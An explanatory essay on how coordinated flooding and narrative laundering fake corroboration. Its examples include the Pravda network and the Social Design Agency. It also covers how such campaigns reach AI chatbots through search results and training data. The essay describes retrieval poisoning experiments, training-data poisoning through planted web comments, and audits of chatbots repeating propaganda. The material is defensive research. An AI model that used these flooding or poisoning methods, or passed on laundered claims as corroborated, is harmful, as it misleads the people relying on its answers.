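# Cross-Partisan Corroboration and Source Independence as Defenses Against Coordinated Flooding

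## Why many reports can rest on one source

Cross-partisan corroboration and source independence are two tests of whether agreement between published reports counts as evidence. Historians, journalists and intelligence analysts rely on such agreement because people who investigate a matter separately rarely make the same mistake by chance. This reasoning fails when the sources took the claim from one another. Propagandists exploit it through coordinated flooding, in which they publish the same claim in many places under one direction so that it looks widely reported. Their audience includes human readers and, increasingly, the AI systems that search the web for those readers.

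### Twelve reports about a hotel

Suppose twelve web pages carry the claim that a government minister's family has secretly bought a hotel. Nine reprint one blog post, some under a new headline. Two are rewrites of the same post. The last is by a newspaper reporter who looked up the hotel in the property register and found a company belonging to the family listed as its owner.

A report is one published page or article that states a claim. Its upstream source is the earlier report, document or person it took the claim from. Eleven of the twelve reports have the blog post as their upstream source and one has the register, so the twelve have two origins.

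A claim is corroborated when another source that gathered its information separately supports it. The nine reprints and two rewrites do not corroborate the blogger's claim. The reporter's story does, even if the blog post prompted the reporter to check the register. The tip does not weaken this support, because the reporter would have written a different story if the register had shown a different owner.

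Source independence means that two reports do not derive from each other or from a shared upstream source. A shared source is easy to overlook. If the blogger had also started from the register, a clerk's error there would have misled both writers, and the hotel story would have a single origin even though neither writer had seen the other's work.

Much copying between news outlets has ordinary commercial causes. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a text-matching program over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the archive and left out the matching articles for many copies. They then sorted 150 of the matched pairs by cause, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. In 52 pairs both outlets had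 run the same news-agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they had licensed the same material. Press releases accounted for eight pairs and a republishing site for one. The remaining 27 were false matches, such as two login pages with the same wording. Many identical reports are therefore weak evidence of a coordinated campaign, and also weak evidence that the claim they repeat is true.

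A campaign can hide among these ordinary copies by laundering a claim, which means passing it through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and it appears independently confirmed. NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, divides the process into placement, layering and integration, terms borrowed from money laundering. In the hotel story, placement would be an operative giving the blogger a distorted account. The two rewrites would be layering if their writers credited "local media" instead of linking to the blog. Integration would come when a member of parliament asked about the hotel in parliament. The center examined 52 cases in the Nordic and Baltic countries, involving 570 actors, and found that domestic actors helped in all eight countries.

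In a similar real case, the Nigerian news site *The Nation* and other African sites reported that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewelry and got a sales employee fired. Russian influencers had made up the whole story, according to Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*.

Circular reporting goes a step further than copying, because the copies then appear to confirm the source they came from. Suppose the blogger notices the reprints and adds to the post, "as several newspapers have now reported." A reader who checks the newspapers will find that their source is the blog. Careless sourcing can produce this loop without anyone planning it.

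### Similar text, dependence, separate gathering and truth

Metales and colleagues distinguish four questions that people may have in mind when they say that sources "agree": how similar the texts are, whether one report derives from another, whether the writers gathered their information separately, and whether the claim is true.

Similar wording is only a clue to dependence. The two login pages match word for word, though neither comes from the other. The two hotel rewrites may share almost no wording with the blog post, even though all their information came from the blogger.

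Sources that don't copy each other may still not have worked independently. Two bloggers could agree over the phone to publish the same false story, each in their own style and with their own made-up details. Comparing their posts would reveal no copying. This is collusion, in which separate sources agree to make the same false claim without copying each other's text.

The number of independent sources doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Ten reporters who each did their own research can all repeat the same error, and a lone blogger can be right. In the hotel case, the register may be out of date, or the company may belong to a different family with the same name. A reader who knows that the reports have two origins knows how much evidence there is, but not whether the minister's family owns the hotel.

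### How readers take repeated claims

In one experiment, citing the same expert repeatedly swayed readers almost as much as citing several different experts. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 online participants fake news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read just one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, confidence that the economy would improve was 15 points higher than in the third group when the articles cited four experts, and 13 points higher when they cited one expert four times.

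The participants were good at identifying afterwards which experts they had seen, so they had not simply missed the repetition. They might reasonably have trusted journalists to vet the expert, and so counted four citations as four endorsements. To test this, the researchers replaced the articles with essays about a Swedish tax policy by students, who plainly lacked the expertise to vet anyone. The gap between four sources and one shrank to a single point. People did discount repetition properly for things that someone can witness directly, which include events but not the ownership of a hotel.

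Later work found people somewhat more sensitive to whether reports share a source. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten mock social media posts in favor of genetically modified crops, citing either the same expert throughout or a new one each time. After four supporting posts, the two groups were about equally persuaded. With more posts, confidence kept rising among those who saw new experts but leveled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had the same result.

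The early gain from repeating one expert leveled off but did not fall, and a campaign may need no more than that gain. In both sets of experiments, the shared source was also printed on the page, whereas laundering removes it.

### How an AI system comes to read the twelve pages

When an AI system with web access is asked about the hotel, it first searches for documents, a step called retrieval. It turns the question into a search query, receives a ranked list of pages, and copies text from the top few into the model's context, which is the text the model can use as it writes. The model then writes an answer based on the question and the copied text.

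A model also retains what it learned from its training data, the enormous body of text its developer used to build it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, therefore distinguishes attackers who control part of the training data from attackers who control documents the model reads during use. The two attacks differ a good deal in speed, cost and how long the damage lasts.

Retrieval is the quicker target. In March 2026 Chinese state television exposed marketing firms that seeded fake reviews online and got a fake brand into the top recommendations of AI assistants within hours. Luo and Chen (2026) then measured this weakness in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, using saved search results for 225 products. They replaced the leading real brand on selected pages with a made-up one and gave the pages to twelve models. One altered page at the top of the list fooled the two most vulnerable models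 in 27% of cases. Further down the list, the rate fell to between 1 and 4%. When the researchers altered all of the top three pages, the rate ranged from 13.3% for the most resistant model to 73.8% for the least resistant. The experiment did not include the work of getting a page ranked, and it concerned shopping, so the figures may not carry over to claims about ministers.

A page ranks more easily in search results when it has less competition. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gave the name "data voids" to search terms for which little relevant material exists. Here, the term means a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate search results. The paper's best example is Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that hardly anyone had searched for until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the gunman to "Antifa,"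 and within hours *Newsweek* had a headline attributing the link to far-right media. Search pages showed the claim but cut off the attribution.

The hotel's ownership is the same kind of void, because nobody had reason to write about it before the blog post. These voids affect chatbots as well as search engines. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, found that chatbots cited the Kremlin-linked Pravda network almost entirely in response to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered.

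Dependent pages can also crowd their sources out of search results without any visible drop in quality. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and had a language model blend each set into twenty new articles written to rank well. The new articles made up two thirds of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed at roughly 68 to 70%, so anyone checking only the answers would not have noticed that most of the evidence behind them was now reworked from other pages and contained no newly gathered information.

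Training data is a slower and less certain target. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a comment an attacker tries to post on someone else's website will end up in training data. In a large web archive, 3.4% of pages had comment sections. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to discard poor material. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 0.13% for each page tried. Earlier research found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. To get that many into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

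A filter for duplicate documents did not change these odds, presumably because it compares whole pages and the same comment can appear on otherwise different pages. In small test models, the planted text shifted preferences between rival companies, but later training removed much of the effect, and more of it in the larger models.

Removing a falsehood from a trained model may require retraining it from scratch, while a polluted search result does harm only as long as it ranks. Both defenses need the individual reports, with their outlets and dates. A retrieval system has these when it answers, but a developer has to check training data before training, while the text still exists as separate pages.

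### Two defenses, two questions

The cross-partisan rule tests whether sources with opposed interests agree, treating a claim as corroborated only if outlets on opposing political sides report it. Editors who support the minister would rather not run the hotel story, so if they do, they presumably found it hard to deny.

To check whether reports are independent, someone traces each one back to its origin. Copies and rewrites of the same original form a chain, which counts as one source however many reports it contains. Sources are independent if they found out separately. In the hotel example, eleven of the twelve reports belong to one chain and the register report has a separate origin, so the count drops from twelve to two.

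A claim can pass either check and fail the other. Suppose the register report didn't exist, and ten of the remaining eleven reports were on opposition sites, while one was a reprint on a site friendly to the minister, where an overworked editor ran it without checking it. The story would satisfy the cross-partisan rule because outlets on both political sides carried it. But it would fail the independence check because the blogger would still be its only source.

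If we restore the register report and all twelve outlets oppose the minister, the story has two separate origins, one of them an official record, so it passes the independence check. It fails the cross-partisan rule because the papers friendly to the minister haven't reported it, but they might well stay quiet even about a purchase that really happened. If it did happen, the rule would reject a true claim because it embarrasses one side.

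Forgers can also fake cross-party agreement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that large groups of coordinated AI personas could produce a "mirage of bipartisan grassroot consensus." This is still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Badji and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, although the components are getting better and easier to obtain. Even without AI, an operator could get the hotel story past both checks by setting up one website for each political camp and inventing a different witness for each.

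## What coordinated campaigns publish and how far it reaches AI answers

The Pravda network, one of the most prolific influence operations on the web, is a group of pro-Kremlin news sites that publish nothing original. Instead of taking the effort to invent a separate witness for each site, it republishes posts in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and channels on Telegram, a messaging app on which anyone can run a public feed. The latest count, from CheckFirst, a Finnish company that monitors the network, is 15,046,455 articles on 88 sites in 47 languages between June 2023 and October 28, 2026 (*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, 2026).

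VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025. Neither step reduced the network's output much. Based on CheckFirst's totals, it averaged about 18,600 new articles a day in 2025 and about 17,300 a day in the first ten months of 2026.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (March 2025) reported a much-quoted estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, that the network had published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. CheckFirst's totals imply only about 3 million for the whole period before 2025, perhaps because CheckFirst removed likely duplicates.

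### How one source becomes many reports

By April 2025, researchers had collected 3.7 million Pravda articles. *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, by the digital forensics lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, listed the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti as the sources these articles mentioned most, with 136,000 and 99,000 mentions. These are small shares of the total because most of the material comes through Telegram. CEDMO's *Global Offensive*, a study of 4.3 million of the articles, puts Telegram's share at up to 75%. The most important suppliers were the channels that posted the most, not necessarily those with the largest audiences.

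*A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025), by the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es, traces this route in detail. It covers the 25 Telegram channels that the network's sites in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque referenced most over six months, excluding channels with direct ties to the Russian state. Nearly a third of the channels' posts appeared on Pravda sites, usually within five to ten minutes, which is too fast for an editor to check them. The channels also passed on posts from more than 1,200 other channels, including those of TASS and Sputnik. A TASS story can therefore reach a Pravda site directly and again through several channels, with a different credit each time. A reader who counts the credits will find several sources, even though they all trace back to TASS.

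Outside sites then make the copies look more credible by linking to them. *Link by link* (2025), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 outside sites that had linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. On 81% of these pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source and didn't mention where it came from. Another 11% mentioned its Russian origin but not the operation behind it, and 3% explained the operation. On the remaining 5%, the link appeared somewhere peripheral, such as a comment section.

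Three quarters of the linking pages came from commentary sites, but The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes had also linked to Pravda articles as if they were ordinary sources. The Gateway Pundit, on the American right, and Jacobin, on the left, had done the same. ISD does not report that these two cited the same article. If they ever did, a story that came from a single Telegram post could pass a cross-partisan rule. Links also raise a page's search ranking, even when the linking page refutes the story, because search engines treat a link as a sign of trust.

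Wikipedia editors also cited the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

The Foundation to Battle Injustice spreads its material more discreetly. It presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. One of its stories is that Ukraine turns the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that when the British think tank Demos tested how AI models handled such stories, the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. Together, these links count as one source. They led to a cluster of sites that reinforce one another, a technique that Miller, who led the study, calls "synthetic laundering."

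Leaked documents show another operator planning to build reference works where people might look up a story. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, dated May 2023 to April 2026. The agency is a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for spreading Kremlin-directed disinformation. A plan called Project 2026 proposes Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and sham think tanks to shape what people and chatbots find. A document on Germany records 200,000 web pages already created and sets monthly targets, including editing 100 articles with search engines in mind and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. The agency also proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia that would include invented crimes by a leading politician.

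In one example of layering, one of the sham think tanks summarized a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and added that Europe faces a political and economic crisis, a conclusion the paper does not draw. Anyone who traced the article to its source would find a real institute and a real paper, and would have to read the paper to discover that the conclusion wasn't in it.

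It is unclear how much of the plan the agency carried out. Baker and Bengani used old domain records to confirm that 42 websites in the files' screenshots had existed, almost all at a single Russian internet address. They also found three Armenian copies of Wikipedia. The hosting company suspended these on June 9, 2026, two days after an election that the prime minister won decisively despite the false stories about him. The agency's own measurements are less trustworthy, because a contractor reporting to its client has an incentive to report high numbers. One file lists 86 million views for an invented story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai.

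Telegram channels that look separate can also have one person behind them. In a case OpenAI described in August 2026, a single ChatGPT user made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the US, France, Poland and Türkiye. One of the channels posed as an American outlet. The user also repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of what the channels were doing.

### Pages in a training archive

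Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, releases a collection of roughly two billion pages each month. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in the archive as of November 2024 and about 40,000 as of November 2025. Even 40,000 pages would be only about one in 50,000 of those in a single monthly release.

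DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised AI training data. For the Pravda network, though, the evidence shows only that its content is in the archive. Developers filter archived material before training, and outsiders can't determine exactly what remains.

To test whether a known article was in a model's training data, the researchers gave its opening sentence to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and let the model continue the text. They used the base version, which has not been trained to act as a chatbot, because base models reproduce memorized text more readily. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published, so they could not use it to test for those articles.

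The results for older material were mixed. The model continued almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023. The archive also collected nearly 10,000 pages that year from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a different Russian operation, but the model reproduced nothing from the site, so a page can evidently be archived without being memorized.

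The test also detects only memorized wording, so it could miss a claim that a model picked up from many differently worded pages without being able to recite any of them. A model that can recite the RT article may still call its claims false when a user asks about them. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result, but that result concerned hidden triggers. Getting a model to accept a claim that thousands of other pages contradict may take far more documents.

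### Six audits of chatbot answers

Chatbot answers are easier to study than training data because anyone can question a chatbot. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published the first large audit in March 2025. Leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave inconclusive replies in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Researchers in Manchester and Bern reused some of NewsGuard's questions a month later for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which appeared in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*.

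Think tanks and a broadcaster published later studies. Siskind's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, examined citations. The Demos study is *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The latest audit is *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that studies how disinformation makes money.

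| Audit | Date | Questions | Systems | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Published March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network; full list unpublished | Leading chatbots | Answers repeating the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 22, 2025 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | Answers confirming the claim; answers citing a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
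| Siskind | October–November 2025 | About 180, on three conflicts | ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 | Answers citing any state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Miller and colleagues | Published July 2026 | 50 claims in three languages, 3,000 answers | Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral | Answers endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR | Mid-July 2026 | 30, on 15 false stories | Six chatbots with web access | Answers that clearly debunked the story | About 75% |
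| Global Disinformation Index | Published October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage, 128 answers per model | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Answers repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70%; 71% |

The failure rates range from 5% to 71%, largely because the groups counted different things. Siskind counted citations, regardless of what the answer said. The memo's list of state-aligned media is broad. It includes Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government largely funds, and Turkey's Anadolu Agency alongside the Pravda network, on the ground that none of them has editorial independence. The memo's figure for Al Jazeera alone is 52%. If that is a share of all answers, like the 57% for state-aligned outlets overall, only about 5% of answers cited a state-aligned outlet without also citing Al Jazeera.

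Readers who regard Al Jazeera as an ordinary news source will therefore draw a different conclusion from the 57%. Pravda and TASS appeared in the citations for 20% of the neutrally worded questions about the war in Ukraine, a narrower finding that is more relevant to flooding. Even these citations don't make the answers false, and Siskind observes that answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited.

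The other audits judged the answers themselves, by different standards. In the Harvard audit, an answer failed only if it confirmed the false claim, so a vague or evasive reply passed. NPR's standard was much stricter. An answer passed only if it counted as a debunk, which required it to open with a correct reply or a challenge to the question's premise, analyze the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reach the right conclusion.

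Meta AI failed this test when asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. The claim came from a fake video that imitated the magazine's branding. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation had turned up. Under the Harvard rules, that caveat might have been enough for the answer to pass.

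The Global Disinformation Index reported the highest rate of answers repeating a claim, about 70%, because it included answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned the reader about it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large in 48%. Answers that presented a claim as true therefore made up about 20% of all Claude Sonnet 5's answers on false or contested claims and about 34% of Mistral Large's, which is closer to the other audits' results.

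Three of the audits also give the share of answers that rejected the false claim, which was 48% in NewsGuard's first audit, 52% in the Demos study and about 75% in NPR's test. NPR's figure is the highest even though it applied a demanding standard, so newer chatbots may well be better at rejecting false claims. However, the tests also used different kinds of stories. NPR's 15 stories had all spread far enough for NewsGuard to have fact-checked them, while the Demos study used stories from a single obscure organization.

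Results depend on the system tested as well as the year. The Demos study included GPT-4.1 Mini. OpenAI told Euronews that this model had been available only to developers and had since been retired (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). Mistral also distinguished between a raw model and a finished product. A developer version lacks some of a consumer chatbot's instructions and filters, so its failures may overstate what ordinary users see.

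An average across AI systems can hide one that performs badly. In the Harvard audit, 34 of the 416 answers cited a Pravda site, and almost all of them came from Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly a third of Copilot's 104 answers cited the network, while the other three chatbots hardly ever did. NPR found a comparable spread among the AI summaries that appear above search results. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

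The wording of the questions also affects the figures. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and did not publish its full set. *Haversack of RAG*, a flyingpenguin blog post criticizing the Demos study, adds that NewsGuard confirmed to a Swiss newspaper that a chatbot failed if it merely agreed with the falsehood in the question. NPR asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true. Google objected that even these queries were "rare" and unlike normal use.

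Google has a point, though that doesn't make the failures harmless. None of the six audits measured how often real users ask such questions, and only the AI companies have the records to find out. A 33% failure rate on hostile questions is therefore not the chance that a person asking about Ukraine will receive a falsehood. That chance could be very small overall but substantial for someone who asks a chatbot whether a strange story they just saw online is true.

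### Manipulation or missing coverage

NewsGuard and Demos attribute these failures to deliberate manipulation, in which operators publish material for AI systems to find. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that data voids explain most of them. It reasons that if a flood of propaganda had changed the models in general, Pravda citations would appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

None of the 34 Pravda citations appeared in the 96 answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The five prompts from NewsGuard produced 14 citations in 160 answers. Another five, which the researchers had matched to very specific stories found only on Pravda sites, produced 20 in 160. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. About ten others presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports," which gives a fabricated story more standing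 than it deserves.

This is good evidence that the flood had not reshaped the chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects, but weaker evidence against manipulation through search. A campaign that publishes on every subject will show up where no better source competes with it, so successful flooding and a data void would produce the same pattern of citations. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially.

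When an operator invents a claim, the operator's own false pages are usually the only ones on the subject. An article in Lawfare gives examples from Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for faked videos and whistleblowers. Its corruption stories about Ukraine name particular luxury properties, including a hotel and casino in Cyprus. When NewsGuard tested ten leading models on such stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

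flyingpenguin argues that the Demos study asked leading questions that its researchers wrote themselves, and never tested whether the models had found the foundation's stories through search or remembered them from training. Repeating the questions with web search off would have helped to distinguish the two. The 437 links make it likely that the models retrieved some of the pages, but a model can cite a page that had little influence on its answer.

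Miller reports that 98% of the pages in the Demos audit gave AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, unlimited permission to extract text, and treats this as a sign of systematic preparation. flyingpenguin also objects to this inference, replying that a common website plug-in applies such a setting automatically and that Demos's own release page has it. The page on which CheckFirst announced its Pravda archive has it too, so the setting is useless as evidence of a plan. flyingpenguin also notes that an earlier NewsGuard audit in Australia had arrived at 16.6% as well, but this is a weaker objection because two unrelated percentages can easily coincide.

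The Social Design Agency's files, which include a monthly target for "training" AI platforms, are better evidence of intent. They show that one operator wanted to influence chatbots, but not that it succeeded. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* warns that Kremlin campaigns inflate their influence to justify their budgets. Researchers who take the plans at face value may end up advertising the campaigns.

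Global Disinformation Index ran a small test of what happens to AI answers when a campaign's pages disappear, which is more useful to know when designing a defense than the campaign's intent. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

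If the result holds up, other pages were probably carrying the same claims. That would fit ISD's finding that hundreds of outside sites link to Pravda articles, and that most of the sites it reviewed don't explain what those articles are. Blocking a campaign's own sites leaves these second-hand reports in place. A check that traced the reports back to the campaign would not need a complete list of the sites that repeat its claims.

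Missing coverage and heavy publishing probably combine to make AI answers less accurate. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse. An audit that records only the final answer can't separate the two effects, but laboratory tests can, because the experimenter controls how many copies the model reads and what else it reads.

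### Why thin coverage matters most for a corroboration rule

A corroboration rule adds little when reliable coverage is plentiful, because an AI system can rely on that coverage without counting the outlets that contradict it. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them rejected the premise.

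On a new or obscure subject, there may be nothing to contradict a false claim. On October 20, 2026, Storm-1516 released a video that falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day. By the next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The pages AI Overview linked to didn't mention the matter. The article treats breaking news as a data void. According to the article, the group probably wasn't targeting chatbots in particular.

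Unlike a fact-check, a corroboration rule can work before anyone has investigated. On the first morning, the accusation had no corroboration, no matter how many accounts had reposted the video.

The Global Disinformation Index recorded an answer that came close to applying such a rule by tracing multiple reports to one interested source. Its researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that only Russian state-aligned sites had carried and that the organization considers false. The model replied that every report it could find came from Sputnik and TASS, which both cited Russia's defense ministry, and that it had found no independent verification.

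Neither model dependably flagged or contradicted the claims it repeated. Claude did so in 60% of the answers that repeated a claim, and Mistral Large in 20%. When the researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, it worded its answer differently each time. One answer presented the capture as fact, and another found no evidence of it. Others attributed the claim to the defense ministry, some with a warning and some without. A user who asked only once could not have known which kind of answer they had received.

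Any such rule is hard to apply because true news is often thinly covered too. If Russian troops had really entered Volnoye that morning, the ministry's announcement might still have been the only report for a day. Attributing the claim to the ministry and adding that nobody else has confirmed it is accurate whether or not the capture happened. Denying the capture would be wrong if it had happened, and dropping every uncorroborated claim would leave the user with no information either way.

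An AI system can also have little coverage to draw on when human readers have plenty. Siskind cites a survey by BuzzStream, a digital public relations firm, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media usually leave their articles free and open to AI systems. A chatbot that applies a corroboration rule may therefore tell its user that nobody has confirmed a story when several newspapers have investigated it separately in articles the chatbot cannot retrieve.

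## Calculating what agreement between sources is worth

How far a reader or a chatbot should believe a story after finding several reports of it depends on how likely those reports would have been if the story were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest when written with odds. A 10% chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, because for every case in which the claim is true there are nine in which it is false. The rule is:

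odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the minister's family secretly bought the hotel. Each site would publish the story 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Each independent report then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it multiplies the reader's odds by 3.

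| Independent reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 12 | 531,441 | 531,441 to 9 | Over 99.99% |

The twelve pages about the hotel come from two sources, the blogger and the property register, so on these assumptions the reader should give the story a 50% probability of being true. Someone who counted every page separately would be almost certain of it. Without the register report, the blogger would be the only source and the probability would be 25%, regardless of how many sites carried the story.

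The ratio of 3 is invented, and real sources have different ratios. False entries in a property register are rare, so the register report might have a ratio of 30. Together with the blog post, it would bring the probability to 91%. On its own, it would count slightly more than three ordinary independent reports, which have a combined ratio of 27. A newspaper allied with the minister would also have a high ratio for a story that hurt its own side.

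Language models depart from Bayes' rule even in simple cases. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that when models received a suggested answer to an arithmetic question, they gave their own initial view only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that the rule requires.

### Why copies break the multiplication

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one report gives no further information about the other. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) illustrates this with flu. A sore throat makes a fever more likely because it suggests that the patient has flu. Once a doctor knows that the patient has flu, the sore throat gives no further information about the fever. Similarly, the stories of two reporters who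 investigate the hotel separately tend to agree only because both reflect the same fact.

Reports can also agree because they share a source. Suppose another site rewrites 90% of what the blogger posts and checks none of it. If the family did buy the hotel, the chance that both pages carry the story is 60% × 90%, or 54%. If the family did not, it is 20% × 90%, or 18%. The ratio is still 3, as it was for the blog post alone. The 90% cancels out because it doesn't depend on whether the story is true.

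In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman makes the same point about people. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a newcomer who counts them will find many people on one side, but their agreement adds nothing to the guru's credibility.

Coordinated flooding is worse because even the original may provide no evidence. If an operator is equally likely to publish the hotel story whether it is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 for each of ten thousand pages leaves them unchanged.

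Readers rarely know for certain which sites belong to a campaign, but even a slight suspicion limits what agreement between the sites can prove. If there is a 1% chance that one operator runs all twelve sites and would publish the story whether or not it was true, the chance of seeing a false story on all of them is at least 1%. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 100, no matter how many more sites join in.

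The ratio is far lower with the publishing rates used above. Twelve separate sites would all carry a true story only about 0.2% of the time, so a campaign is the more likely explanation for complete agreement. The twelve reports have a combined ratio of about 1.2, compared with 2.9 for a single report under the same suspicion of a campaign, and they raise the reader's estimate from 10% to only 12%. Complete agreement would be much less suspicious for a major event that nearly every outlet covers.

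### Sources that share some of their errors

Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Ten property agents who estimate the hotel's value may all use the same outdated sales figures and otherwise rely on their own judgment. Statisticians express this overlap as the correlation between the agents' errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the agents are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the average of n estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

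n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This number is the effective sample size, a measure from survey research. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent agents. A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more never raises the total above 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2. If a single agent is typically off by €1 million, the average of ten independent estimates would be off by about €320,000. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be off by about €740,000.

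In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind for sources whose errors are related and called them "remarkably low."

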